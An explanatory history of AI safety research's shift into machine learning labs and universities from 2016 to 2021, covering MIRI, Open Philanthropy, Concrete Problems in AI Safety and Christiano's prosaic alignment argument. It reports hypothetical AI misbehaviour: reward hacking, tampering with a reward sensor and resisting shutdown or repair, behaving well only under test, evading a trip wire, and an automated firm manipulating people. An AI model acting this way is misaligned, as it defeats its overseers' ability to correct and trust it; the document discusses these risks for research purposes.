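# How AI Safety Research Moved into Machine Learning Labs and Universities, 2016–2021

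## Where AI safety research was done before 2016

AI safety research is technical work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, mostly harm that their operators never intended. Around 2015 very few people did this work full time, and most of them worked at small nonprofits and institutes with little connection to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. By the end of 2021 much of the work had moved to machine learning groups in universities and to the companies building the most capable systems, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

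### Some basic terms

Most of the progress in AI during the 2010s came from deep learning, which uses large networks of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing rules for it. They measure how wrong its output is and run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. The trained network may recognise faces or translate sentences, but nobody can tell how it does so just by reading the numbers.

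Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives points, and training makes the actions that led to points more likely. Reinforcement learning combines well with deep learning, since a deep network can choose the agent's actions.

Work that makes such systems more powerful is called capabilities research. Safety researchers study whether a powerful system will do what people want. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) reports that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, whose builders first work on acceleration but also need steering once it picks up speed. The two kinds of work can overlap in practice, because a method that gets a system to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better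 product.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an old experiment in which a search program had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This met the test in a way the designers had not foreseen. The result was harmless here, but the worry is that much more capable systems could find similar shortcuts.

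Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly describes it as the question of how to create agents that act in line with their user's intentions. Soares and Fallenstein set a stricter requirement, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned only if it reliably pursues *beneficial* goals, because an operator's intentions may not be beneficial.

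### MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a few academics

Open Philanthropy's August 2015 survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organisations working on the subject. Two each ran on about $1 million a year, and the other three were too new to have a budget figure. Open Philanthropy later became the field's main funder.

The older of these was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the danger and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013, according to a later Open Philanthropy grant write-up, the institute changed its name and made technical research its main activity. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, reports that the research team grew from three people to six during 2015,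 a year in which MIRI took in $1,584,109. Much of that came from individual supporters. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reports that the summer fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history of the group in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the subject to a wide public. While he was working on it, FHI hired its first technical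 AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. FHI's budget for 2013 was about £700,000.

Scattered academics also worked on AI safety, mostly alongside other research. The best known was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. He became a research adviser to MIRI in 2015 and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) a year later. Russell was an exception. Open Philanthropy's survey found that the problem received very little dedicated attention, and very little of it from people with real expertise in machine learning. Some in the field thought the question premature. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark that Karnofsky (2016) quotes in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial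 Intelligence*.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's researchers used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning agent would work, whatever technology people eventually used to build one. They did not run experiments on neural networks. *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced MIRI's plan in December 2014. MIRI began calling the programme "agent foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second programme it was starting, which was closer to machine learning.

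Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy from chess to defend understanding a problem in theory before building a system to solve it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal program that would search the tree of all possible moves and work backwards from the end. No computer can search the full tree, but practical chess programs are based on the idea, and without it nobody could explain why their shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody had yet described an equivalent ideal solution for general intelligence. They accepted that engineers often build things first and understand them later, but argued that this is the wrong order when a mistake could be catastrophic.

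One of their problems was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from facts a person already knows. For example, a ball might be dropped into a box containing a machine of ramps and levers and come out of one of two chutes. Someone might know every part of the machine and still be unable to work out which chute it will be. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case. It deals with missing facts, such as which machine is in the box, and assumes that anyone who has the facts also knows everything that follows from them.

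Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how badly this can go with a digit of π. Call φ the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ happens to be true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because in formal logic any statement implies a true one. Now, the laws of probability require that if A implies B, then

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

So a perfect reasoner has to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has computed the digit. The theory rules out a probability of about 10%, which is the sensible answer for a person who hasn't done the calculation.

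A good replacement has to meet at least two requirements. It should respect known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other don't add up to more than 1. It should also learn from patterns, so that after many digits of π it expects each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often. Bourgon reports that by the end of 2015 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, and the two looked incompatible.

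The 2016 paper brought them together by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. The prices pass the test if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from them. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for successive far-off digits. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader could keep selling shares at that price and gain 20 cents on each, on average, so the price must move towards 10 cents for the reasoner to pass. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm with this property exists. They also called it "ultimately impractical", since it uses resources inefficiently and many of its guarantees hold only in the very long run.

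That result was typical of the programme in that it was a real advance on an old question but far from any system that a company might build. An early objection appeared in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. One reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. The reader thought that safety and capability would have to evolve together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

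### The Future of Life Institute grants of 2015

The first sizeable funding for academics came from outside the universities. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston under the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. A subsequent open letter called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, mostly for technical work, according to a 15 January announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015). Tegmark told Carrier Management (2015) that such a fund was needed because all the investment so far had gone into making the systems more intelligent.

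Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years, or roughly $190,000 a team. Musk supplied about $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. One winner, Russell's group at Berkeley, worked on how AI systems might learn what people value. Another, Tom Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, studied how a learning system could notice that it had met a situation it could not handle. Other projects dealt with law, economics and autonomous weapons.

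Open Philanthropy called this the first funding round that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on the subject, in its account of the grant. The round funded academics new to the field, but also groups already working in it. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total, and MIRI received $250,000 over three years for agent foundations.

According to Open Philanthropy, some cutting-edge topics, including deep learning, were somewhat under-represented among the winners. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped university overheads at 15% of a grant. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long application forms had put them off, but it did not get to ask them.

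### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for unusually effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving to reflect its move towards advising other donors as well. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

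AI safety research has its roots in effective altruism, a research field and community that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Effective altruists tend to favour problems that are large, tractable and neglected. AI risk looked very neglected and possibly very large. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

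Open Philanthropy was interested in field-building, which means paying for people, posts, students and meetings so that a field expands, rather than backing a single line of research. In its survey, it reasoned that a mature research field takes years to grow and that AI might come sooner than expected. It acknowledged a good argument for waiting, which was that if the danger was decades off, people who could see it clearly would do the important work later, and early efforts might turn out redundant.

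The people funding and advising on this research formed a small circle. Karnofsky's technical advisers on AI, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped review the FLI applications. Dewey left FHI and by 2016 was running Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of relying on three junior researchers who were in no way a representative sample, but he thought he learned more from their detailed discussions than from surveys in which experts answered off the cuff.

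### What each kind of workplace offered

A researcher who wanted to work on AI safety in 2015 could look for a job at a nonprofit, a university or a company, but each option had drawbacks.

Staff at a nonprofit like MIRI did not have to teach, ship products or meet journals' requirements, so they could spend years on a question that no academic department recognised. They also worked in relative isolation. Open Philanthropy struggled to find people qualified to assess MIRI's work, and had strong reservations when it did assess it in 2016. Funding depended on the goodwill of donors, some of whom left, as the investor Peter Thiel did in 2015. An organisation that spent $1.65 million a year in total could not have bought much computing power, which hardly mattered for mathematical work but would have limited experiments on large neural networks.

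Universities have standing, and students who can carry a subject elsewhere, but they also impose constraints, as FHI's history shows. Sandberg recalls that in the lean early years staff felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills. A fifth of FHI's income up to 2016 came from the insurer Amlin, for a study of risk models in insurance. Because FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty, hiring senior people from other disciplines was nearly impossible. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sandberg partly blames FHI for neglecting university politics. A computer science department would have been a more natural home for machine learning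 work, though it too had far less computing power than the big companies.

The companies had far more money. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI started at the end of 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, about 140 times the whole FLI round. Their staff could use large computing clusters, work with very good engineers and study the newest models before anyone outside saw them. But an employer can decide what its staff work on and what they publish, and its interests may conflict with theirs. Coefficient Giving still argues for charitable funding of AI safety on the grounds that companies gain quickly from more capable AI, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people.

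Open Philanthropy's guess by 2016 was that safety researchers would probably do more good at the top AI labs than at MIRI. This rested mainly on the intuition that safety research goes best when it is closely tied to cutting-edge capabilities research. Open Philanthropy added that it remained to be seen what safety work the labs would produce.

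## The case made in 2016 for doing safety research within machine learning

Open Philanthropy relied largely on intuition in guessing where safety researchers would do the most good, but three pieces from 2016 gave fuller reasons for bringing safety research closer to machine learning. In May, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would prioritize AI risk. In June, six machine learning researchers published a list of safety problems that their colleagues could start on immediately. In November, one of the six, Paul Christiano, argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on systems built with the methods then in use.

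### Karnofsky's case for making AI risk a priority

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress further work could make). Karnofsky thought AI risk did extremely well on importance, very well on neglectedness and reasonably well on tractability. He planned to give it more senior staff time in 2016 than any other cause, though not necessarily more money, because few projects were ready for a grant.

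The importance of safety research depended heavily on Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He had only moderate confidence in that figure, but high confidence that the chance was at least 1%. Deep learning had recently made fast progress on very different tasks. In a standard image recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. He thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough to produce transformative AI. His advisers and three other researchers had drawn up a list of the main things AI still could not do, and found nothing on it that clearly required decades of trial and error. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same period.

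The list was unpublished, so outsiders could not check this part of the argument, and Karnofsky did not expect them to find it very convincing.

On neglect, he complained in a post for Open Philanthropy that there was "fairly little intersection" between people at the safety organisations and people with substantial experience of mainstream AI research. He wanted leading researchers to take leading roles, but their field gave them little incentive to. He also feared that a funder who pushed a line of research without these researchers' support could do harm, because other researchers might take the subject less seriously.

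Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to give a lot of weight to the argument that methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would almost certainly be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, which was the possibility that worried him most, it might well use methods related to existing ones. Second, after talking to researchers about specific open problems, he had come to think that many were worth working on however long transformative AI took to arrive. In one of these problems, a reinforcement learning system discovers that it can tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then tries to stop anyone from shutting it down or repairing it. The system might behave well in every test and find this strategy only after its operators had given it access to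 the wider world.

He also argued that even if the early research turned out to be useless, it would help build a community able to work on the problem later, and that such a community is hard to build without concrete problems.

### Why Karnofsky stopped deferring to the experts

Karnofsky first heard about the danger in 2007 and had been a public sceptic, publishing a long critique of MIRI in 2012. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, recalls being bothered most by how few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. His best candidate for such a counterargument was the difference between a tool, which gives people information to act on, and an agent, which acts by itself. If future AI systems were mostly tools, MIRI's scenarios would be much less likely.

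Holden Karnofsky gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its reception surprised him. None of the researchers he saw criticising the book used his argument that AI could be built as tools rather than agents. The excitement about reinforcement learning also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and deep networks looked very hard to inspect.

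He concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. This affected what a funder should do, because Open Philanthropy had good reason to listen to machine learning researchers if they had studied the risk and dismissed it, but could help them start studying it if they never had.

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside its own circle, and deliberately sought out critics. It held 25 of these conversations and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent researchers it expected to be very sceptical declined to talk, so it may have missed the best objections.

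### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that researchers could begin to study with existing systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They focused on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

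Two of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" arise when designers give the system the wrong objective. One is negative side effects. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't account for the vase. The other is reward hacking, in which the system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own vision.

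Listing every object that the robot must not break would be hopeless, so the authors looked for a general penalty on disturbing the world. One simple version would be to penalise the distance

d(sᵢ, s₀)

between the present state of the room, sᵢ, and its state at the start, s₀. Unfortunately, a robot trained this way would also resist changes made by other people. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But it isn't always clear what doing nothing means, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

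The next problem, scalable oversight, arises when people can judge the robot's work, but only occasionally. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training agents that see their true reward on only a small fraction of their attempts and must learn which more readily available signals predict it. Such an agent might learn an Atari game from a few true scores, relying on the score display the rest of the time.

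The last two problems can occur even if the objective is right. Safe exploration means trying things out while avoiding actions that could do serious damage, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. Amodei had seen a similar weakness in speech recognition, where systems trained on clear American speech did badly with other accents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed building a speech system that could tell when its own transcription was likely to be wrong.

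Several of the ideas in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were old. Researchers had worked on safe exploration for years, and MIRI and FHI had written about reward hacking in more philosophical terms. The paper added an agenda in the ordinary language of machine learning, with an experiment to try for each problem. It avoided scenarios about superintelligence on the grounds that they led to needless speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, likewise complained on Google's research blog that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

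This mattered for recruitment, because a researcher could now work on AI safety without accepting an argument about superintelligence. That August, Conn (2016) published a conversation with Amodei, *Transcript*, for the Future of Life Institute. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI, at which researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then described work on control and transparency. Amodei thought that many critics of long-term worries had simply not seen how anyone could work on them. The new paper posed the problem so that a researcher could "sit down and write a paper on it". Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of such worries, praised its authors as "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei said that since he joined OpenAI, a number of people had told him they wanted to work on these topics, some of them new to machine learning and some already established.

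This is one author's account, from two months after publication, and it doesn't show how many of those people went on to do the work. Still, the paper was popular with groups that often disagreed. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone, and MIRI described the agenda as "very promising". Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a short post named after the paper, recommended the paper as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. His enthusiasm is therefore weaker evidence than an independent reader's, particularly as Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had also helped shape his view of when transformative AI might arrive.

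### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

Christiano's argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, using learning methods like those of 2016 with far more data and computing power. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align such a system.

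He started from the claim that prosaic AGI was a real possibility. He put the chance above 10% because he knew of no convincing argument against it and simple learning methods had repeatedly done better than expected.

He also claimed that nobody knew how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning can train a system to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit, but many things people want are hard to measure. He imagined an automated company trained to maximise profit, which might make cheaper goods but might also manipulate people and influence government policy. Its owners and the law could restrain it while it was weak, but they might not be able to once it became much more capable than they were. Developers could agree to limit their systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

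Christiano next argued that waiting would not help much, though a common reply to worries about AI is that people will know what to do once they can see the actual machine. Prosaic AGI, by definition, involves no new insight into intelligence, so building it would mostly fill in technical details. He thought that having the finished system might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution.

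He even gave a limit on what the missing details could be worth. Suppose that the right approach to alignment depends on which of several designs developers end up using, and that the likeliest design has probability p. Researchers who bet on that design will be right with probability p, so knowing the answer in advance can speed up their work by a factor of at most

1/p.

If the most likely design has a one in four chance, the gain is at most fourfold, which is useful but hardly a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

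From these premises he concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. His conclusion did not depend on deep learning leading to AGI. Even if AGI needed a new idea, its builders would probably still use many of the same techniques, and alignment researchers would have to deal with the problems those caused. He also thought a concrete model was one of the best aids to progress, even for someone sure that at least one big change was still to come. If alignment turned out to be easy, researchers could solve it soon and move on.

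Christiano's argument supports a choice of what to study more clearly than a choice of where to work. He thought existing alignment proposals were so undeveloped that researchers would need good new ideas before they knew which experiments to run, and a person can look for such ideas at a nonprofit or a university. Amodei's argument gives a stronger reason to work beside the people building the systems. He wanted to guess at a problem, test for it, and revise the guess, as scientists in other fields do, which requires working systems.

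### Why short timelines favoured machine learning

All these arguments are stronger if advanced AI might arrive soon. Karnofsky thought a philanthropist should treat a 20-year horizon as urgent because research fields grow slowly. If he had thought advanced AI had a negligible chance of arriving in that time, he would still have funded the cause, but with a lower priority. *Concrete Problems* contained no such forecast, and its authors expected their work to be useful for both near and distant risks. But the sooner powerful systems arrive, the more they will probably resemble the systems researchers can test solutions on now.

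Christiano argued most directly that the chance of powerful AI arriving soon was a reason to work on machine learning. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if it arrives later, because early work has the highest returns. If the chance of early arrival is only 10%, the early cases have a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the later ones have a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. More than half the expected value of the work then comes from early arrival, even though it is unlikely. Prosaic AGI is also most likely in the early cases, since there is less time to discover something different. However, the tenfold figure was a rough guess, and with a factor of two the later cases would dominate. People who expected to have many decades had more reason to invest in basic theory.

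MIRI followed some of the same reasoning. MIRI (2016) announced in May that half its research team would spend most of the next year on safety problems in advanced machine learning. In slides from that August, MIRI (2016) listed the programme's assumptions, including that AGI might arrive within 20 years and that it was useful to focus on such short timelines.

### Objections and replies

One objection was that solutions found in weak systems might fail in strong ones. In MIRI's paper on its new machine learning programme, Taylor (2016) insisted that solutions must also work for systems far more capable than any that existed, and so could not rely on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Amodei and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with one of their own suggestions, which was to leave a deliberate weakness in a system's reward as a trip wire that would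 reveal any attempt to cheat. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat in some other way.

Amodei answered that the dangers Bostrom described were largely the same problems that existing systems had, but in more powerful systems, so work on the current versions should help researchers understand the later ones. He called his disagreement with people like Bostrom tactical, since he didn't deny that the extreme scenarios might happen. His answer is plausible for reward hacking, where the mechanism is the same at any scale. It is less reassuring about a system that behaves well only because it knows people are testing it, because no system in 2016 could do that.

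Another worry was that companies would do this work without help from charities. Amodei pointed out that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that asked its owner a question every two minutes, so industry had its own reasons to work on scalable oversight. MIRI avoided problems that it thought academic and industry researchers were well placed to solve. Karnofsky accepted that the labs might cover everything important and make his plans unnecessary. He went ahead because there was still little dedicated work compared with the number of open questions.

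MIRI's deepest objection was to the machine learning methods themselves. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training deep networks, can produce a system that performs well without anyone understanding how it reasons. For example, a network that learned to predict which mathematical claims are true would have to handle logical uncertainty somehow, but its developers would not learn how. MIRI thought that only a small fraction of possible advanced AI designs could be aligned at all, and that developers were unlikely to arrive at one without a principled understanding of what they were building. It therefore hoped to inspire different ways of building AI. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, later wrote of seeking an alternative to gradient descent designed for transparency from the start.

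Supporters of doing safety research within machine learning accepted that neural networks were hard to understand. Karnofsky had become more worried about AI partly because networks were so opaque. But Christiano replied that nobody had shown the problem to be insoluble. He argued that to prove this, MIRI would have to rule out every possible solution, including ones no one had thought of yet, and that its arguments fell far short of that.

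He also doubted that a new foundation for AI would solve the practical problem. Safety researchers were a tiny part of the field and could not expect to out-invent everyone else. If their principled system was much less capable than its rivals, many developers would use the rivals. He therefore looked for ways to align systems built with whatever methods worked best, without making them much less competitive. He didn't know whether this was possible, but thought it worth trying even if MIRI was right. A clear demonstration that such systems could not be aligned might persuade AI researchers to change their methods or agree on limits, and he doubted that much weaker evidence would.

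## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's research, 2016–2019

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy instead gave it $500,000 for one year and published a long, frank account of its reasons.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked insiders and outsiders to read a sample of MIRI's research. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from its agent foundations programme.

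Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty. Two set out MIRI's separate algorithms for respecting logical relations and for learning from patterns. A third, logical induction, did both at once, but MIRI had not yet written it up. The fourth was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.

The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about themselves. An AI system that redesigns itself might try to prove that the new version will reason correctly. If the new version reasons the same way, the system has to prove that its own methods are correct, which Gödel's theorems show is impossible in full generality. Fallenstein and Kumar built a limited form of this self-verification in HOL, an existing system for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

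Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four papers so that two of them read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Beckstead wanted the outsiders to judge how new, difficult and significant the results were as computer science. The advisers also had to judge how much the risk from AI would fall if more work of this kind were done. Separately, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda could improve safety, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Then Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

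### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done much more. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

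*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) contains some of the reviews, with replies. One outside reviewer was quite enthusiastic about the general area and called MIRI's researchers smart, but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another thought the assumptions in the paper on learning from patterns were too general for either useful theory or practice. Soares agreed with almost all of the second review.

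The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for making AI safe. Some thought that solutions might help but would be hard to find. The strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky worried most about that possibility, so this judgment counted heavily against MIRI.

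Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It published most of the reviews of the finished papers but only summarized its own reasoning about relevance, so outsiders could check its judgment of the work's quality more easily than of its usefulness.

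One adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of what better research might look like. Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates how much reward each available action will bring. Some estimates are too high by chance, and an algorithm that keeps picking the highest one tends to pick those, which makes it overoptimistic. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by choosing an action with one set of estimates and judging it with another. The adviser saw it as a model for safety research because it addressed a form of overconfidence in a system people used.

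Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but thought MIRI could leave it to machine learning researchers. He added that many of the questions MIRI took on instead were an awkward fit for academia, and that this was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them.

### The case for working beside capabilities research

In the same review, Open Philanthropy said that it and its advisers had the intuition that safety research was most promising when "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research". It therefore worried that MIRI's staff, except for Jessica Taylor, a recent hire, had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. But it thought that funding MIRI would generally not draw people away from the top AI labs, where it guessed they would do more good.

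Later in the same document, Open Philanthropy said the intuition was about "cutting-edge machine learning research". The difference matters when choosing between universities and companies, because a good university group can do machine learning research and test safety ideas on real systems. But if safety researchers need to work alongside the people building the most capable systems, most of them have to join a company.

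The review could not show whether either version was right. Open Philanthropy did not put any lab's safety work through the same process. Five papers could show that one theoretical programme was moving slowly, but not that the same people would have done better at Google or OpenAI.

The advisers were also not neutral. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, Olah was at Google Brain, Amodei at OpenAI, Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. All four had just helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different agenda from MIRI's. They had chosen to work on safety within machine learning, so it would have been surprising if they had preferred MIRI's approach.

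They may well have been right, and Open Philanthropy would have struggled to find other people who knew both machine learning and the alignment problem. But it was relying on people with a stake in the answer. One of them worked at OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy the following year.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. The amount was close to what Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academics in the field. It said it did not rate MIRI's research alone as highly as theirs, and was also funding MIRI's other contributions.

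Open Philanthropy supported MIRI mainly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it. Everyone involved agreed that this work deserved some support. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's staff deserved some compensation for the large amount of time they had put into the review.

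The reviewers might also have been wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone. Ordinary research funders were unlikely to support it, so the money could do a lot of good if its ideas were better than they looked. Open Philanthropy also wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches might fail, and thought MIRI's pessimism suited it to this. MIRI's research might also improve with its machine learning programme, which was too new for the review to cover.

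Open Philanthropy also had a reservation about MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating, which it believed had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. This mattered to Open Philanthropy because it wanted to bring those researchers into the field.

### Whether the method was fair

The sample probably did not show MIRI at its best. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would produce valuable work. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had worked on with MIRI, since he was now one of the judges. These precautions were sensible, but they made the review a better test of whether to expand MIRI than of MIRI's work as a whole.

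Logical induction, the strongest result, got the least scrutiny. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so none of the outside academics saw it, and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Soares had also suggested a paper about agents that have to predict one another, which appeared at a mainstream AI conference. He thought it had a better than 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than for any of the four papers the reviewers read.

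Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares had little confidence in his forecasts for the outside reviewers, but they make it possible to check whether Open Philanthropy learned anything new from the reviews.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that reason about themselves | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
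| Respecting logical relations | 20% / 60% / 20% | Mostly unexcited |
| Learning from patterns | 35% / 57% / 8% | Added little, and one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion to see why the results mattered. If so, the reviews were weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, a lukewarm review multiplies the odds that MIRI had made real progress by

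Pr(lukewarm | progress) / Pr(lukewarm | no progress).

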